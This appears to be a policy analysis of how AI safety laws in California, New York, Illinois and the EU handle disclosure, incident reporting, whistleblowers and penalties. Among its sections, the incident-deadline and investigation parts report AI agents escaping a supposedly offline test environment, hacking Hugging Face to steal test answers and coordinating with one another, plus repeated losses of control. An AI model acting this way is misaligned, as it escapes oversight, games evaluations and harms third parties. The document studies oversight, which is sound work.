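The public could learn five things about a government test: whether it took place, when, which version of the model was tested, what the testers found, and whether officials asked for changes. Of these, Anthropic disclosed that a government test of Fable 5 took place and roughly when. For the findings, readers have only the company's summary, which combines the results from all testers. The government published nothing before the launch that could have confirmed or corrected that summary.

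There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers misuse the model. If officials released the questions in their hacking benchmark, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid becoming "covered". Foreign governments could also learn from the questions which kinds of attack worry the National Security Agency most. Developers have commercial secrets, such as the abilities and launch dates of unannounced models. They might also stop handing over versions without safeguards if they expected the press to report the results.

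When the government withheld the records in October, it cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of official advice. It said the list of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. These reasons are stronger for some records than for others. A company's customer list is ordinarily confidential, but it is hard to see how an account of the government's legal authority would help a hacker. The framework is harder to judge because it may contain sensitive details of the benchmark. But since it sets out a procedure for companies, it should also have parts that officials could release safely, such as how to apply and how long a review takes.

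Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagined an administration that gave one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refused it to the other. He had no evidence that this had happened, but the present arrangement might keep any such evidence from emerging. A government could reduce the risk without exposing anybody's customers. It could publish its criteria for choosing partners and how many it had accepted or rejected, then name the partners once the model was on general sale.

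Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If UK AISI counts as one, a developer following the order would give the US government its period of access first. If it does not, UK AISI may get American models later than it used to, or only after release. British ministers have declined to say which models UK AISI can see, so the public might not notice the change.

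Public findings can protect developers as well as users. Suppose CAISI had announced when Fable 5 came out that the model's safeguards had resisted every universal jailbreak but that narrow ones still worked. Officials could then have compared that finding with the jailbreak another company reported in June. If the jailbreak was narrow, they would have had to explain why a known weakness now justified a recall. If it was universal, Anthropic would have found it harder to dismiss, and its customers would have understood why they had lost the model.

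A workable rule would delay most disclosure until the day the developer first gives the model to outsiders for their own work. Before then, even disclosing that a test took place can reveal a company's plans. On that day, the government could name the model and version it tested, give the dates, and state in broad terms whether the model crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards worked. It could publish technical details of a weakness after the developer repaired it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

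Developers should also disclose government requests for changes, because these show how much influence the government has. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have done this in two sentences, one saying that officials had asked it to start with a limited group and another saying that they had withdrawn the request on a given date after further tests. OpenAI did disclose the request, but the news of its withdrawal came from an anonymous source, and the White House disputed it.

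## Who can check the disclosures and what happens after a breach

The main reason to make developers publish safety information is to let others hold them to it. That requires someone who can discover that a statement was false or that a company broke its own rules, and someone who can act on it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, but it used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state has not announced a penalty under SB 53.

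### From a public statement to a penalty

California's lawmakers took their "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how SB 53 applies it. Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

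Suppose a developer reports on 1 March that its new model stayed below the company's limit for biological weapons and that an outside team had tested it. Specialists might notice within days that the test was too easy and press the company to repeat it before anyone misuses the model. If a journalist learns in May that the outside team only started work in April, anyone can compare that date with the report, and the attorney general can pursue the developer for making a false statement.

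The process fails at the start if the developer's disclosure is too vague to be false. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures. If the report had said only that "external expertise informed our assessment", the journalist's discovery would not have contradicted it.

Enforcement can also fail because nobody outside the company knows what it did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).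 An auditor could ask to see the outside team's contract and find the April date without waiting for a leak. But the developer hires the auditor, so some of the doubts about developers choosing their own evaluators apply here too.

Even a successful investigation may come too late to affect the model involved. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 the day after the suit.

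### What each group can see

| Information | The public | State officials | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Everything except redactions | The published version | The published version |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Nothing | Confidential summaries, in California now and New York from 2027 | Whatever the developer puts in its Model Report |
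| Safety incidents | Anonymised, combined information once a year | Individual reports | Reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice |
| Full Model Report | A summary, if the Code requires one | Nothing | The whole report |

The AI Office has the best chance of catching a misleading claim about a test, because it can read the results and sample outputs. But it has to protect trade secrets, so an official who finds a mistake in a company's public summary may not be free to explain it.

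In California and New York, a developer can redact a public document without anyone's approval, but it must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. Keeping the original makes a later investigation possible, but California's SB 53 doesn't give the public or Cal OES a right to see it. The attorney general would probably have to subpoena it.

A company can resist a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered one with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state went to court without records it had been demanding for weeks. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

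California also exempts incident reports, employees' reports to the attorney general and the summaries on internal use from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the public will get a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. This kind of reporting works well for hospital infections, where there are thousands of cases, but only a few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES reviewed two incidents in a year, it could hardly describe them in useful detail without revealing which companies were involved.

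Officials can at least share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find it confusing that some states restrict sharing what they learn about internal use, because that information is among the most likely to matter for national security and federal agencies are better able to act on it.

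### False statements and the size of the fines

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

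The company has to meet both conditions of that exception. The exception would protect a developer that ran a careful test, reported a low score and later found a bug in the test. But if a developer announced that it knew of no way around its safeguards without ever having looked for one, a court could find the statement unreasonable even if the developer sincerely believed it.

Google's August 2025 statement to TIME about UK AISI's checks on Gemini 2.5 would be a harder case if a company made it today. The statement might be literally true, even though the institute received the model only after its release. The attorney general would have to argue that it misleadingly implied testing before release, and that the difference was material. Google would have a reasonable defence because it also admitted the late access.

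| Jurisdiction | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

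The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The New York and Illinois figures come from Davis Wright Tremaine. In New York, the department can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it.

A company that California classes as large has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, or 3%. An American fine would so hurt mainly through the publicity and the court record, unless the state found many violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a misleading sentence that stays on a website for 100 days could count as one violation or 100.

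California's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule. The attorney general would have to use some other law. Private citizens cannot sue for a penalty under SB 53, and Illinois doesn't give anyone a private right to sue either.

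### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, and Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

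OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that, based on its tests and the judgement of its internal experts, the model had not shown such autonomy. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

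That reply has two notable weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

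The good-faith exception may not help OpenAI much. It protects statements, including OpenAI's claim that it complied, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation with no such exception. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI broke the rule even if it sincerely believed otherwise, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI wrote the text and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. Letting companies resolve ambiguous wording in their own favour afterwards would give them a reason to write ambiguously.

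Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public cannot tell whether officials cleared OpenAI, are still investigating, or never opened an investigation.

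### Employees who report problems

An OpenAI safety researcher would know far more about such a dispute than the Midas Project could. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or using contracts to stop them from doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe the information but don't need proof. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a journalist.

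If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to retaliation, such as a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the employee accused.

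The weak point in SB 53's whistleblower protections is who qualifies for them. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A safety evaluator clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring might not, and an outside contractor probably does not. California's general whistleblower law still protects staff who report a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken.

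The special protection for covered employees matters because SB 53 leaves so much legal. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model after a single weak test, an engineer who thought the model was dangerous would have no violation to report. The engineer would need the special protection, which only covered employees have.

### Incident deadlines and the Hugging Face attack

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred, or know enough to reasonably believe so. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

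If a developer discovered an incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to notify New York by noon on Thursday 4 March and California by 16 March. The European deadlines in the Code of Practice range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

The information required in an incident report to California would fit in one paragraph. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

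The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

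OpenAI probably didn't have to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death from stolen model weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They think the first two conditions were arguably met, because the models bypassed their restrictions and OpenAI had not designed the test to make them escape. But the models may have used every available method without hiding anything. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

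There is a reasonable counterargument. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will evade its developer's control or carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, and so cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. These models did both on a small scale, which is some evidence that a later model could do it on a large one. But a company would have to make that judgement about itself within 15 days, knowing that it need not report if it answers no. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring the judgement before the report, because a regulator needs the report to find out whether deception occurred or the risk increased.

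They would instead require a report whenever an event reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure, even if nobody is harmed. The developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller account after containing the problem, and officials could ask for details afterwards. The public still wanted to know, for instance, how hard the environment had been to escape and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs.

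OpenAI itself asked for part of this in August. It wanted California to require monitoring of models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### The investigations of OpenAI

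Because SB 53 did not require a report, a coalition of 15 states sought transparency from OpenAI by letter on 4 August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. Such a letter can embarrass a company but does not by itself compel an answer.

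California opened a formal investigation in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The press also reported that week that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Bonta sued on 16 November, partly over disclosure. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly monitored, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but by his account it refused to give details of every incident.

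OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took misalignment seriously and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The older laws have advantages for the state. A court can order a company to stop a nuisance, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause allows only fines. The Unfair Competition Law allows no more than $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misled customer separately, so the total can far exceed $1 million. The state also does not have to show that a statement concerned a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths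 or injuries.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and relies on general consumer law, not on rules for frontier models. The Google dispute of 2025 had milder consequences. The British government did not say whether it thought Google had kept its pledge.

These cases suggest that disclosure laws may matter most as a source of evidence for enforcing other laws. If a company publishes a detailed account of its monitoring, a future prosecutor can compare that account with the company's internal records. Bonta's argument about misleading assurances, for example, relied on assurances that OpenAI had made publicly.

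### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Congress could end most of these requirements by passing a law that overrides the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. In its 2026 national framework, the administration also called for a federal law to override state rules on AI development.

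An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the Constitution or existing federal law already forbids the state law, or persuade Congress to override it. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January.

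Companies have a better argument for one national rule than for none. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The EU option was partly reasonable, because the Code demands much more than SB 53. But signatories send most of the required information to EU regulators confidentially, so Californians would have lost the public report. An agreement with CAISI need not produce any public document. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules and supporting a California bill on independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

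SB 53 has a sensible way to divide the work between federal and state governments, but only for incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal rule alone, but breaking that rule also violates California's law. New York has a similar arrangement and requires copies of the federal reports. If Congress used the same method for transparency reports, companies would write one report and states could still enforce the requirement.

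A company could also challenge the state laws as unconstitutional. xAI has sued California over AB 2013, a different law that makes developers describe their training data. It argues that the law destroys trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. The speech argument could also apply to SB 53, because a company that does not believe catastrophic risk is real must still publish its approach to it.

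### Two public scorecards

Outsiders also put pressure on companies by ranking them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses, from its training data to how people use its models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

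The fall in scores overstates how much individual companies regressed, because the researchers had added new indicators and new companies. The score also measures only openness, so a company could earn a point for disclosing that it had done no safety testing. IBM, for example, does not make the most dangerous models. Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a developer could improve its score considerably without disclosing more about weapons or loss of control.

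The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the AI Safety Index. Independent experts read evidence on each company, including its answers to a survey, and give it letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, they graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or D-minus. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass human abilities.

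Those grades come closer to what most people want to know, but they depend more on the graders' opinions. The experts also can't see the companies' internal records, so a company with good practices and poor paperwork may get a lower grade than it deserves. OpenAI received its C+ months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither the experts nor readers of OpenAI's safety reports could have known how well its test environment would contain its agents.

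Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect the following month, so their scores can serve as a baseline for later ones. If Meta and xAI score higher in later editions, the law may be part of the reason.

### Cost, polish and the fear of bad news

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals for California would raise costs for younger developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The concern is real for mandatory monitoring and cybersecurity, since OpenAI said that its own new safeguards for training and testing had required substantial engineering and delayed its research.

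Those costs come from making tests safe, and reporting costs much less. California asks smaller frontier developers for half a page of basic facts, and training a model with more than 10^26 operations is already beyond most start-ups. New York also charges large developers for the office that supervises them, which seems fair because taxpayers would otherwise pay for it. Arnold and Llerena note that reports at fixed intervals could reduce the burden further.

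The worry that disclosure rewards polished documents is harder to dismiss. A company with good writers can describe weak tests impressively, and the Transparency Index would give it points for doing so. Requiring more pages would make this worse. Disclosure helps more when it includes information that makes a bad test hard to disguise, such as dates, sample sizes, raw outputs, or a report in an outside evaluator's own words. For example, the EU demands randomly chosen outputs, so the company cannot select the ones that make it look best.

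The most serious objection is that companies may stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. For example, OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta then used the number against the company in the complaint and in remarks to the press. Another company's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off not counting these incidents.

Yet Bonta also blames OpenAI for missing the signs that its agents had escaped, and says the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A company that avoids looking for such signs may therefore face a worse lawsuit than one that looks and reports what it finds. That deterrent works only after an accident, so lawmakers should not rely on it alone. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Lawmakers could also require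 courts to count a prompt, complete report in the company's favour when setting the fine. SB 53 already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, but does not reduce it for candour.
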